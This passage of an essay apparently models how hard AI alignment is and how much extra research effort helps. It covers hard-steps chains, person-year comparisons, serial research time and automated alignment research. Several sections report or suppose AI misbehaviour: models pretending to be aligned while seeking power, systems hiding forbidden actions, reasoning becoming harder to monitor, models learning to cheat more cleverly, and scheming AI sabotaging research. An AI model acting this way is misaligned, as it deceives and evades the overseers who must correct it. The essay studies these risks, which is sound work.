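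*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* ranks difficulty by the techniques that would be needed to align a system powerful enough to transform society, whereas Olah uses historical comparisons. At each level, the methods from the levels below would not be enough.

| Level | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training without clearly bad goals |
| 2 | Careful training on feedback from people |
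| 3 | Additional feedback from AI systems |
| 4 | AI help in supervising work that people can't check alone |
| 5 | Better supervision developed with the help of AI researchers |
| 6 | Supervision that also inspects a model's internal workings |
| 7 | Risky experiments on contained systems that evade supervision |
| 8 | A theory, worked out in advance, of how AI systems generalise |
| 9 | A new kind of AI to replace deep learning |
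| 10 | Nothing, because alignment is impossible |

The levels are in order of difficulty but aren't equally far apart. The post suggests that the jumps between levels 5 and 6 and between 7 and 8 may be large, and that some higher-level techniques may turn out to be easier to develop than lower-level ones. So somebody who thinks the field has reached level 3 and needs level 6 can't conclude that three hard steps remain, because reaching level 4 alone might take one lucky insight, ten, or only routine engineering.

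The required level may also rise as models improve. The post estimated that the leading models at the time needed level 2 or 3, roughly what developers were using, but that a slightly more capable model might need level 5. In that case, the field could keep completing steps without getting closer to finishing.

Like the marginal chance, the scale draws attention to cases where the difficulty is just beyond what the field will reach without help. Olah recommends supporting methods that nobody would otherwise work on and that would reduce the risk in at least some scenarios. But the post also points out that an insufficient method can make systems more useful and hide their faults, which the formula for the marginal chance leaves out. Work on level 3 could therefore solve the problem if level 3 is enough, but do harm if the difficulty is level 7.

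### Counting person-years

The estimate that alignment is 10 to 20 per cent finished comes from an attempt to convert Olah's scale into person-years. This approach finds when earlier projects had received as much work as alignment has now, then compares how advanced alignment looks with how advanced they looked at that point.

| Work done so far, in person-years | Steam-engine safety had reached this by | Rocketry had reached this by |
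|---|---|---|
| 3,600 | about 1870 | about 1945 |
| 10,000 | 1880 to 1890 | about 1950 |
| 27,000 | 1895 or later | about 1954 |

Engineers had nearly finished the work on steam-engine safety by the 1890s. In 1870, 75 to 88 per cent of that work was still to come, although they had already improved safety valves and understood much of the physics. By this comparison, it is a stretch to say that alignment has got that far, so alignment is probably harder than making steam engines safe. In 1954, an American test rocket flew about 200 miles, and most informed people thought a Moon landing was decades away. By the same comparison, alignment is further along than that, and therefore probably easier than Apollo.

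Both conclusions depend on knowing how far along alignment is, which the comparison was supposed to show. Someone who thinks most current work won't apply to superhuman systems would place alignment near the rocketry of 1945 or earlier, and the same figures would then suggest a problem as hard as Apollo or harder. Both projects also succeeded, whereas a fair sample would have to include projects that people abandoned or are still working on, such as fusion power.

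The amount of past work is also uncertain. Different language models, given mainly the same survey of the field, produced estimates of 3,500 to 7,900 person-years and 3,800 to 12,600. Estimates using more sources went up to 26,000. The estimates differed mostly in how much they added for people the survey had missed, and a comparison of them found no clear reason for the difference. Including related research on how AI models learn raised the upper figure to 27,000.

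How much work the field has already done matters more than whether alignment is as hard as Apollo. Suppose the field has done 10,000 person-years of work and the prior over the total needed is log-uniform above that. If the upper limit is 270,000 person-years, the highest total implied by the comparison, the next person-year has a 30 in a million chance of finishing the job. Raising the limit to 3.7 million, the top estimate for Apollo, lowers the chance only to 17 in a million. With that higher limit, the chance is 40 in a million if the field has done 3,600 person-years and about 7 in a million if it has done 27,000.

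If accepted, the guess that alignment is 10 to 20 per cent finished would narrow the prior a great deal. The implied total of 18,000 to 270,000 person-years spans a factor of 15, so a log-uniform prior over it would put 85 per cent of the probability within a single factor of ten, but Cotton-Barratt's test for real uncertainty about scale allows at most 30 per cent. The evidence behind the guess is too weak to justify that much confidence, though it makes it unlikely that the remaining work is trivial.

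Even a correct estimate of the percentage of alignment work already done would be a poor guide to when the rest will be finished. In 1954, rocketry had received less than 1 per cent of the work that Apollo would eventually take, yet people landed on the Moon fifteen years later because the American government paid for a vast expansion of the effort.

### Has the field completed any steps?

Direct evidence about the remaining steps has to come from alignment research itself. In November 2025, Hubinger looked back at three ways in which a model might acquire bad goals, and at the probabilities he had given them at the start of 2024:

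- Learning to predict huge amounts of text might by itself produce a misaligned model. He gave this a 5 to 10 per cent chance of being a catastrophic problem.
- Further training by reward might bring out a misaligned character that the model had learned to imitate. He gave this 10 to 15 per cent.
- Heavy training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company, might produce an agent that seeks power and pretends to be aligned. He gave this 20 to 25 per cent.

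By late 2025 he had reduced only the first figure, to between 1 and 5 per cent, because models had grown much larger without the first problem appearing. Developers had met the second problem, but in an easy form, because the models wrote out their bad reasoning where people could read it. He still considered the third problem the most worrying, and developers had hardly met it because they had done little training of that kind.

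If we take the middle of each range and treat the three problems as independent, the chance that at least one is catastrophic falls from 37 to 34 per cent, so two years of larger models made little difference to his overall estimate. At most one possible hard step has disappeared, and it disappeared because the problem didn't arise. Under a flat prior from 1 to 20 steps, certainty that there is one fewer raises the marginal chance per expected idea only from 5 to 5.3 per cent.

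Jan Leike, who leads another alignment team at Anthropic, is more optimistic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports his view that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as models improve, instead of having to get everything right the first time. If so, alignment depends more on ordinary engineering than on a series of lucky insights, and n may be small. But Leike says the field has been working "on easy mode" because models weren't yet really superhuman, and that somebody still has to do the work. He and Hubinger agree about the most important gap in the evidence, and differ mainly on how much steady improvement will help with it.

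Other researchers changed their views more. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even if alignment makes no more progress. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks the risk depends strongly on how hard people try, and could be as low as 7 per cent with international coordination and a large investment in safety, though this high elasticity is his judgement rather than a measurement.

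Later evidence is less reassuring. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that one of Anthropic's newest models is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found the written reasoning of a recent model harder to monitor than that of an earlier one. Hubinger called the known cases easy largely because people could read the models' reasoning, and that advantage is shrinking. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they weren't allowed to take.

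In lectures in November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training models on human feedback, argued that penalising a model for cheating sometimes teaches it to cheat more cleverly. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, put the chance of an AI takeover at about 50 per cent if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. This figure isn't directly comparable with Dalrymple's, because the two rest on different assumptions about what people will do and cover different outcomes. But the field hasn't narrowed its prior very much if well-informed people still give figures this far apart.

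The most specific evidence of a completed step is about whether good behaviour learned in one setting carries over to others. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models in several ways and tested them on fictional dilemmas in which a model might misbehave. Training a model to advise people about their ethical dilemmas reduced its misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though its role in the test was quite different. Training on stories about AI systems that behave well, and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

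That last result matters because a developer who looked only at the test would have thought that both methods worked. It also fits with what Lindsey wrote seven months later, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Some training carries over much better than other training, but Anthropic can't yet reliably produce the kind that carries over well.

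To see how much such an experiment should change a prior, suppose somebody gives a 30 per cent chance that a training method will still work on far more capable models. If it will, it has a 90 per cent chance of passing a test like this on today's models. If it won't, it might still have a 60 per cent chance, since many methods work only until models become too capable for them. Passing then raises the probability that the method will keep working from 30 to 39 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the increase stays modest unless methods that will fail later would usually fail the test now. Hubinger wants researchers to build *model organisms*, small systems with deliberately created faults, partly to test methods on something closer to the hard cases.

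Even the list of hard steps is changing. Many researchers once hoped to understand AI models completely by reverse-engineering them. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, a Google DeepMind team explained that it had turned from that goal to more immediate safety problems. Lindsey describes a similar shift at Anthropic, where the team now prioritizes work likely to help within 6 to 18 months. Anyone who had counted complete understanding as a hard step now has to decide whether alignment needs it. If it doesn't, n is one smaller than they thought, and if it does, n is unchanged but fewer people are working on that step.

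## Can more researchers, or AI researchers, bring the solution forward?

Counting researcher-years assumes that a hundred people working for one year are equivalent to one person working for a hundred years. This assumption matters more with cheap AI labour, which could add many researcher-years in a single calendar year.

### Work that takes 25 years

Some alignment researchers think calendar time is scarcer than people, and they illustrate this with a toy model. Suppose that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in pieces that take one person five years each, and different people can work on all of them at once. The other 100 come in four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people help.

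Twenty people would need 50 years to do all the work, and forty would need 25. Hiring more than forty wouldn't shorten that, so 4,000 people would also take 25 years. The researchers who use this model think a more realistic way to get the 900 person-years is to have 1,800 people work for ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time.

The long pieces represent work that needs new concepts. On this view, fields often form around slightly wrong ideas, and a new generation then has to learn the field's tools while still young enough to see the problem differently. A field that needs three such generational changes can't fit them into five years, however many people join. Observing how existing AI systems behave is much easier to divide among many people.

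Now suppose that AGI is 26 years away, and a project immediately completes all 900 person-years of the parallel work but brings AGI two years closer. Alignment would have been solved in time without the project, but now it won't be, because nobody can finish the long pieces in 24 years. Researchers sometimes defend work that makes AI more capable by saying that it advances alignment even more. People who believe in the toy model reply that such work usually does more harm than good, because it leaves less time for the serial work in exchange for progress on parallel work that wasn't the bottleneck.

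The harm is less severe when the amounts of serial and parallel work are uncertain, but it can still outweigh the benefit. Suppose the serial part of alignment could take from 2 to 200 years and the parallel part from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years, with independent log-uniform priors. A field of 1,000 people with ten years left has a 35 per cent chance of finishing the serial part and a 75 per cent chance of finishing the parallel part, so it has a 26 per cent chance of finishing both. A project that adds 1,000 researcher-years of parallel work, a whole year's output for the field, raises this by only about 0.4 percentage points. The project does net harm if it also brings the deadline forward by more than about two months, whereas the threshold would be a year if there were no serial part.

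The toy model doesn't specify whether the four long pieces can run side by side. The 26-year example requires this, and if the pieces had to follow one another, they would take a century. The model also leaves open whether building AGI has a serial part, a question one reader raised. If it does, the deadline depends mainly on progress on that part, and alignment researchers who speed up only the parallel part of AI development may hardly affect the deadline.

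Others doubted that alignment needs so much serial work. One critic argued that engineering can go much faster in wartime, when governments assign more people to it. The reply was that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet, because nobody knows what a solution would involve even in principle. Another critic thought rough practical methods might be enough if they stayed slightly ahead of AI capabilities, since developers could use each generation of aligned systems to help align the next.

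A critic also asked for numbers, since almost everything people do affects the deadline a little. This critic cared most about the period between people understanding roughly how to build AGI and the arrival of strong superintelligence, and thought each doubling of it might be worth 0.5 to 1 per cent of the value of the future. Keeping real systems close to what is technically possible might lengthen that period. If so, some work on capabilities could bring AGI closer and still make the period longer. The defender of the toy model expected people to build superintelligence before they understood what it would consist of, in which case there would be no such period to lengthen.

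### Do researchers stack?

A related claim is that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that ten of them don't get ten times as far as one, because each has a different picture of the problem and can't build on the others' work. Sandberg's team model assumes the opposite, since everybody's ideas count towards the same total. The usual reply to the claim is that more people try more directions, so somebody is more likely to be pursuing a fruitful one.

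These views differ over whose insights can be combined. Suppose a solution needs three ideas, and each researcher has 0.3 ideas on average in ten years. If people can use one another's ideas, N researchers collect them N times as fast as one, and the Erlang formula applies to the team. If they can't, one person has to have all three, and the team amounts to N separate attempts:

P = 1 − [1 − P₃(0.3)]^N

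| Team | Chance if people share ideas | Chance if one person needs all three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people for 10 years | 58% | 3.5% |
| 20 people for 10 years | 94% | 7.0% |
| 10 people for 20 years | 94% | 21% |

When researchers can't share ideas, doubling the team doubles the chance of success, while doubling the time multiplies it by about six. If there are n hard steps and the chance of success is small, that chance grows roughly in proportion to the number of researchers and to the nth power of the time. So the optimists and pessimists are both right, because extra researchers help even when they can't combine their progress, but they are a poor substitute for extra years.

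The second column also assumes that the attempts are independent. If everybody has learned the same framework, and it has a 5 per cent chance of being sound, no number of recruits can raise the field's chance of success above 5 per cent. The argument for sampling more directions is therefore strongest for recruits who would try something nobody else is trying.

### Decades of research in a month

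AI researchers might shorten serial time by thinking faster. In the 2013 debate about MIRI's chances, Shulman argued that if 10 to 50 people could build a safe AGI within 50 years, then 100 to 500 AI systems that were not very superhuman, running 1,200 times as fast, should be able to do it in less than a month. At that speed, they would do a hundred years of thinking in a month and finish one of the toy model's 25-year pieces in about eight days.

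Wei Dai doubted that such systems would have the right abilities. Wei Dai argued that the hardest part is philosophy, including questions about consciousness, decision theory and the foundations of mathematics, and that a system could be a powerful problem-solver without being any good at it. Shulman replied that the system would only need to predict what human philosophers would conclude. Wei Dai answered that a system able to do that would probably be far beyond human ability in other fields and therefore dangerous.

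Shulman had smaller tasks in mind. A system might look for a proof that a computer could check, or predict how useful a researcher would find each of ten papers. The researcher would then read one at random and score the prediction. Wei Dai objected that people would still do much of the work, perhaps most of the philosophical part, so it was hard to see how 50 years could shrink to a month.

The arithmetic supports this objection. If 5 per cent of the 50 years has to stay at human speed, that part takes two and a half years. To finish everything in a month, people could spend only about 15 days in total on the parts that the machines had to wait for. Shulman suggested that the systems could check one another, with people inspecting a random sample. Wei Dai thought this was risky because such a fast project leaves hardly any time for monitoring. He also expected the same systems to help more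 with making AI capable than with making it safe. Shulman agreed that the plan was risky and that it depended on how well companies and countries could coordinate.

Thirteen years later, AI systems can find proofs faster than mathematicians can understand them, but their judgement is weaker. In METR's tests of November 2026, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Wei Dai expected this imbalance, but it may not last, since METR also found that models are getting better at tasks that are hard to score.

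### Which research can AI take over?

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats automation as a stage on the way to a solution. The aim is to build an *alignment MVP* (minimum viable product), an idea he takes from Leike. This is an AI that safely does all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Carlsmith argues that building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if people could eventually build an aligned superintelligence unaided, they could also build an alignment MVP. It would then help them do the remaining work much faster.

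If he is right, humans need only reach the MVP themselves, which could be much easier than solving the whole problem. But the chance of success then also depends on how likely the MVP is to finish the work in time. Carlsmith points out that people might build one and still fail because they gave it too little time or computing power.

He expects automation to be easiest where people can tell good work from bad. They can judge some research by whether a number goes up. In what he calls normal science, they can usually settle disagreements with experiments and mathematics. He puts a lot of alignment research in this group, such as testing whether a model hides bad intentions after training. Conceptual research is harder to judge because people can only think and argue about it. In alignment, it includes clarifying what an agent is, describing possible threats and making the overall case that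 a system is safe.

Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that an MVP needs no major conceptual advance that experiments can't test. Automated empirical researchers could then help people judge the conceptual work. For example, they could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data and see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to rediscover them. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether AI helps people find errors they would otherwise miss.

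These experiments are promising, but philosophers agree more about which arguments are good than about which conclusions are true, and alignment researchers disagree even about which existing alignment work is good. A model trained to satisfy its judges may learn their biases. Worse, a model with its own aims might sabotage the research or deliberately do it badly. Carlsmith thinks getting good research from such a model would be frightening and would probably require people to judge its output very well.

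*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* tries to forecast the order in which AI will speed up different kinds of research tenfold. It scores ten areas from 1 to 10 on seven factors, including how clear the feedback is, how much the work depends on insight and whether a scheming AI would want to sabotage it. A higher score means AI should speed up the area more easily.

| Area | Weighted score |
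|---|---|
| Alignment theory | 4.04 |
| Methods for supervising AI on work people can't easily check | 4.76 |
| Interpretability | 5.53 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 5.93 |
| Average of five safety areas | 5.21 |
| Algorithms for the first stage of training | 5.37 |
| Making training and use of models more efficient | 7.09 |
| Software that lets models act as agents | 7.35 |
| Average of five capabilities areas | 6.45 |

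The scores combine one person's judgements, made after about a week's work, with ratings by language models, so the decimals mean little. Alignment theory's score is low, and it would be lower still without the full 10 that theory gets for needing hardly any computing power. That factor supplies 72 per cent of its total, and its average on the other six is only 1.6. Clear feedback contributes most to the advantage of capabilities research, and the forecast that capabilities will speed up first still holds without the scheming factor.

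A commenter disagreed about the length of the tasks. They argued that once models do well on week-long tasks, developers will need very long tests to tell whether a change has improved the models, but much alignment research could still use short tasks. Companies could also give safety researchers a head start, for instance by letting them use a new model a month before anyone uses it to improve capabilities.

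### How much faster is research already?

The best evidence comes from inside AI companies, and most of it concerns capabilities. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and concluded that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Zvi quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It attributes most of the gain to AI and rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause. So far, AI mostly assists people instead of working alone. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR acknowledges in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

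Staff who use Anthropic's most capable internal model report a much larger benefit. On average, they estimate that they are about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Both figures could be right if AI speeds up 55 per cent of the work twelvefold and doesn't affect the rest. In that case, even infinitely fast AI would make the work as a whole only 2.2 times as fast. But METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next year. The figure of 12 may instead be too high, since people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

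At OpenAI, agents complete many shorter research tasks, but people remain central. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varied a lot with the kind of work. It was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but only 35 per cent for launching them.

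In METR's tests, public models succeed about half the time on 27-hour tasks. OpenAI's agents succeed about as often on research tasks roughly a tenth as long. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from this kind of gap that benchmark results greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research, and that the exaggeration is growing. The gap is a good reason not to count an AI agent's 27-hour task as 27 hours of a researcher's work, but a weaker reason to expect slow progress, because the success rate of OpenAI's agents on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months.

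For alignment, the effect depends on which work speeds up. If capabilities research goes twice as fast, a deadline that was ten years away arrives in five. Alignment work that also goes twice as fast loses nothing, but work that takes as long as before has only half the time. In the earlier example, the chance of finishing the serial part falls from 35 to 20 per cent. Companies can offset some of the loss in parallel work by moving people to alignment, but this doesn't restore the five years lost for serial work. OpenAI recorded 77 per cent more working weeks on safety and alignment in September than in January.

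### When AI does 99 per cent of the work

*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* shows that if AI systems will soon do nearly all alignment research, the value of a person's work today depends on how human and AI work combine. In the additive model, a solution needs a certain amount of research and it doesn't matter who does it, so a person's work today may add little. In the multiplicative model, people direct the AI systems and judge what they produce, so a better human understanding of the problem makes all the AI work more useful.

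Suppose people will do 10,000 researcher-years of work by the deadline and AI systems will do the equivalent of 990,000, or 99 per cent of the total. The prior for the amount of work required is again log-uniform from 10 to 10 million researcher-years. In the earlier example, this prior gave a newcomer's year of work a 7 in a million chance of making the difference.

If human and AI effort add, the total is one million and an extra human year raises it by one part in a million. That year then has a 0.07 in a million chance of making the difference, a hundredth of the earlier figure. If they multiply, research output is proportional to human effort times AI effort, so one more human year on top of 10,000 raises output by one part in 10,000, however much the AI systems contribute. Under a log-uniform prior, only the percentage increase matters, so the chance stays at 7 in a million.

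The truth could lie between the two. If 1 per cent more human effort raises output by only 0.2 per cent, the chance is about 1.4 in a million, still twenty times the additive figure. The chance would be lower if today's understanding becomes outdated before AI systems do most of the work.

Even in the additive model, today's work becomes less valuable only if returns diminish. If three hard steps remain and success is unlikely even with AI, the chance of success added by each extra unit of effort grows as the square of total effort. A hundredfold increase in total effort then makes an extra researcher-year 10,000 times as valuable, though it may still be worth very little.

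So far, the evidence on AI-assisted research seems to fit the multiplicative model better, because people still have to choose the questions and recognise good answers. One commenter on the essay found language models useful only for questions the commenter could almost answer already, because on other questions they couldn't spot convincing wrong answers. If language models learn to judge research as well as people do, human understanding will matter less and the additive model will fit better.

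Another commenter thought better supervision methods would help more than expertise in any one problem, because they would let everyone use more powerful models safely. The essay's defender replied that nobody can yet measure whether a supervision method makes a stronger model as safe as a weaker one, and that finding out would itself take fundamental research.

Another suggestion was to work now on problems that a few years of human effort could make easy to automate. Suppose a theorist spends three years turning a vague question about AI goals into a mathematical conjecture. Thousands of AI agents could then try to prove it, and a computer could check their proofs. The three years would add almost nothing to the total researcher-years, but they could save decades of serial time, provided the conjecture captured what mattered about the original question.

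## Why do critics reject these models, and what are the replies?

Some critics reject the form of these models. They doubt that research consists of hard steps, or that everyone's effort adds up to one total. The complaints about serial time and production functions also belong to this group. Others accept the form but think the probabilities are wrong. Still others object to using expected values at all when the outcome depends on discoveries nobody has made yet. Because of this last objection, a modeller who has defended a prior still has to justify multiplying it by eight billion lives.

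### Did evolution have any hard steps?

The best-known use of the chain model is Carter's, and it may be wrong about evolution. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) revisit his 1983 argument in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. Carter considered whether intelligent life typically takes much less time to evolve than the Sun's lifetime, about as long as it took on Earth, or much longer. He rejected the first option because people should then find themselves on a much younger Earth, and he could think of no reason for a long delay. He thought the second would be an unlikely coincidence. He therefore accepted the third, which led him to the hard-steps model.

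Geologists can readily suggest reasons for a delay. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need air with at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen, and oxygen reached that level for good only about 400 million years ago. Humans therefore couldn't have lived here for the first 91 per cent of the Earth's history, however lucky evolution had been. Complex cells and animals needed less oxygen, but the air contained almost none for the first half of the Earth's history. Microbes produced the oxygen, and once they had started, the rise to modern levels may have required only time.

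Carter's followers also point out that the supposed hard steps seem to have happened only once each. Mills and colleagues examine the five most popular candidates, which are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and humans. They argue that a step can look unique without being improbable:

- Other lineages may have taken the same step and died out without a trace. An amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired its own photosynthetic structures about 100 million years ago, long after the ancestors of plants had done so. Biologists know of only three such species. If they had lived and died a billion years ago, nobody would have heard of them.
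- The first lineage to succeed may have taken all the available space and food, so that later ones never got started.
- Success may have destroyed the conditions that made it possible. Life began without oxygen and then filled the air with it.

Mills and colleagues propose testing the hard-steps model by checking whether oxygen-rich atmospheres are common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. They don't claim to have refuted the model.

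In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson grants that any one of the steps might have waited for the right conditions. But he thinks Mills and colleagues still have to explain why the steps are roughly evenly spaced, and why the typical gap is about as long as the roughly billion years the Earth has left. Hard steps would produce this pattern, and without them he sees only a remarkable coincidence.

The spacing supports him less than he suggests, because it is almost too regular for the hard-steps model. Mills and colleagues put the average gap at 0.84 billion years and the shortest at 0.5 to 0.6 billion, so no gap is much below 60 per cent of the average. If chance alone divides a period into k gaps, the probability that all of them are at least 60 per cent of the average is 0.4^(k−1), which is 6 per cent for four gaps and 1 per cent for six. Some of the regularity may come from how people picked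 the candidate steps, since Hanson and others had proposed even spacing as a sign of a hard step.

In research, a tool or a body of data that makes a discovery possible plays the role of rising oxygen. The length of the wait then depends mostly on when the tool arrived, and little on luck. Historians can sometimes tell whether a delay came from a missing tool or from bad luck, because several people should make a discovery soon after it becomes possible, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus.

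The two explanations have different implications for a funder. Suppose the mathematicians can't find their proof until somebody writes a new kind of software, which is equally likely to appear at any time in the next twenty years. Once they have it, the proof takes them six months on average. With a deadline in ten years, they have a 47.5 per cent chance of finishing in time. Doubling the team adds 1.25 percentage points, but getting the software a year sooner adds five.

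For alignment, the missing condition might be AI models capable enough to show the failures that matter, but those models would also bring the deadline closer. The algebra of the chain model still holds wherever the steps depend on luck. However, the model's success with evolution is not a good enough reason to use it for alignment.

### Is most of the work wasted?

Some alignment researchers accept that the field needs difficult advances but deny that most of its effort contributes to them. In their view, a field usually has one central bottleneck, and whoever gets past it changes how everyone else approaches the field's problems. Earlier work on smaller problems is then lost unless it happens to fit the new approach.

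Others reply that many fields advance by small gains that combine well. Better training data improves an AI system whatever optimiser its developers use, and so do faster chips. Medicine, mechanical engineering and computer chess have also advanced largely in this way. The first group answers that these fields can advance by small gains because somebody has already solved their central problem. That may be true, but many people in deep learning didn't notice when their field's central problem was solved, and some still haven't, so alignment researchers might not notice either.

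A mechanical engineer who joined the argument thought the answer depended on how closely you look. One or two bottlenecks hold robotics back at a time. Gearboxes were once the bottleneck, then processor speed and motor power, and more recently vision and batteries. Once a part is good enough, it gets small refinements. For a new surgical robot, though, the bottleneck is usually working out what the robot has to do, and even the best design is useless if engineers get that wrong.

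The disagreement about alignment is largely about timing. The optimists concede that a new paradigm will probably come before AI becomes wildly superhuman, but they think it may come after AI systems have taken over the research. People could then hand over to systems whose judgement they had tested in other ways. One optimist thought careful use of current methods could reduce the risk of handing over to superintelligence to perhaps 25 per cent. The pessimists reply that a safe handover already requires solving what they regard as the central problem: telling good research from convincing rubbish, and making sure that each generation of AI keeps the next one aligned.

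*My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* sides with the optimists, predicting that future advances in capabilities will resemble past ones and won't completely break existing alignment techniques. Anthropic has had trouble getting good behaviour to carry over to new settings, which is a reason to be cautious about this prediction.

If the pessimists are right, a researcher's value depends on whether they work on the bottleneck, and by more than either side tends to notice. Suppose only 500 of the field's 10,000 researcher-years go into the bottleneck, and the log-uniform prior from 10 to 10 million researcher-years describes the bottleneck alone. The field's chance of success then falls from 50 to 28 per cent, and an extra year on anything else is worth nothing. An extra year on the bottleneck has a 145 in a million chance of making the difference, twenty times the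 earlier estimate of 7 in a million.

That assumes the newcomer knows where the bottleneck is. If they have a 1 in 20 chance of picking the right problem, the figure falls back to 7 in a million. So the objection seriously weakens estimates that count every alignment researcher equally. It is less of a problem for the single-difficulty model, which can leave out irrelevant effort if somebody can identify which effort is relevant.

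### How long do simple ideas take to find?

A log-uniform prior is meant for people who don't know the scale of a problem, and Yudkowsky thinks we know more than that. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, he imagines a textbook from a hundred years in the future that contains all the simple ideas that work robustly in practice. He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months with that textbook, but he expects that finding the ideas themselves would take them decades and that they don't have that much time.

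*“Obvious” Insights Take Time*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book about superintelligence, gives examples from the history of neural networks. Scientists proposed these networks in 1943, but it took about sixty years for anyone to find that networks with many layers are easier to train if their random starting numbers are scaled down. For decades, most networks used the *sigmoid*, a smooth curve that squeezes every number into the range from 0 to 1. The *ReLU*, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, is far simpler and usually works much better.

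One reply is that "decades" is an average. An insight that has the same chance of arriving each year, and takes 30 years on average, has a 15 per cent chance of arriving in the next five. When someone made this reply in a discussion of Yudkowsky's argument, another participant pointed out that a simple method usually takes several insights, plus further ones to remove whatever it doesn't need. The first person accepted this.

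Whether the steps must be done in order makes a big difference. If the field needs three insights that take 30 years each on average, its chance of having them all within five years is about 1 in 1,500 if they must be found one after another, and about 1 in 280 if separate groups can look for them at once.

Suppose a field of 1,000 people has five years left and finds insights in proportion to its size. One more researcher-year raises the chance of success by 28 in a million if one insight is missing, and by 0.4 in a million if three are missing and must be found in order. Someone who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that one is missing and a 90 per cent chance that three are would estimate an increase of about 3 in a million. Yudkowsky's examples could therefore justify a lower estimate than a vague prior gives, but a negligible estimate would require being nearly certain that several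 insights are missing.

The examples are also not a fair sample, because the supplement picked ideas that took a long time and left out ones people found quickly. Kunihiko Fukushima used one of its examples, the ReLU, in a network in 1969, but the field took decades to see how useful it was, partly because few people had computers fast enough to train the networks that benefit most. The delay therefore had more to do with conditions such as computing power than with luck. It is still bad news for alignment, where recognising a good method is one of the hardest parts.

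### Multiplying many stages

Yudkowsky also objects directly to chains of steps, because they can make success look too unlikely. *Multiple Stage Fallacy* illustrates this with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican presidential nomination into six stages, gave him at most a 50 per cent chance at each, and arrived at about 2 per cent. By late March, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put Trump's chance at 75 per cent.

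The probability for each stage should assume that all the earlier stages succeeded, but people who only imagine those successes rarely change their minds as much as they would if they saw them. Some stages may also be avoidable. For example, Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid the convention fight that Silver had listed as the sixth. And because people tend to give middling probabilities, anyone can make an outcome look improbable by listing more stages.

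The rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is sound, and a commenter on *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy* mocks the idea that anything is wrong with it. But the numbers must really be conditional, with each one assuming that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose alignment needs five methods to all work, and the field's general approach is equally likely to be good or bad. Each method has a 90 per cent chance of working if the approach is good and a 10 per cent chance if it is bad, so taken alone it has a 50 per cent chance. Multiplying five of those gives 3 per cent, but the correct answer is 30 per cent, because each success is evidence that the approach is good. After four successes, the fifth method has a 90 per cent chance.

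If a chain of steps has an unknown rate of ideas, finding the first ideas quickly is evidence that the rest will come quickly too. Modellers can't learn from success in this way if they treat the rate as known, so those who use chains should nearly always treat it as unknown.

Pessimists can make this mistake as easily as sceptics. The dialogue in *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy* considers the argument that two dozen things will change when AI systems become too powerful to correct, and that developers won't get them all right at the first attempt. If each has an independent 95 per cent chance of going well, the chance that all do is only 29 per cent. But by the same reasoning, image generators would be impossible, because they have to get hands, birds and colour combinations right. They exist because those problems weren't independent. A commenter objected that nobody got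 image generators right the first time. Developers could keep trying because a bad picture does no harm, which won't be true of a flawed superintelligence.

*Disjunctive Arguments Can Be a Reverse Multiple-Stage Fallacy* describes a related error, in which someone combines the probabilities of many routes to an outcome after slightly overestimating each one. In the five-method example, a pessimist who treated the failures as independent would put the chance of at least one failure at 97 per cent, when it is 70 per cent.

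### Can anyone give odds on a discovery?

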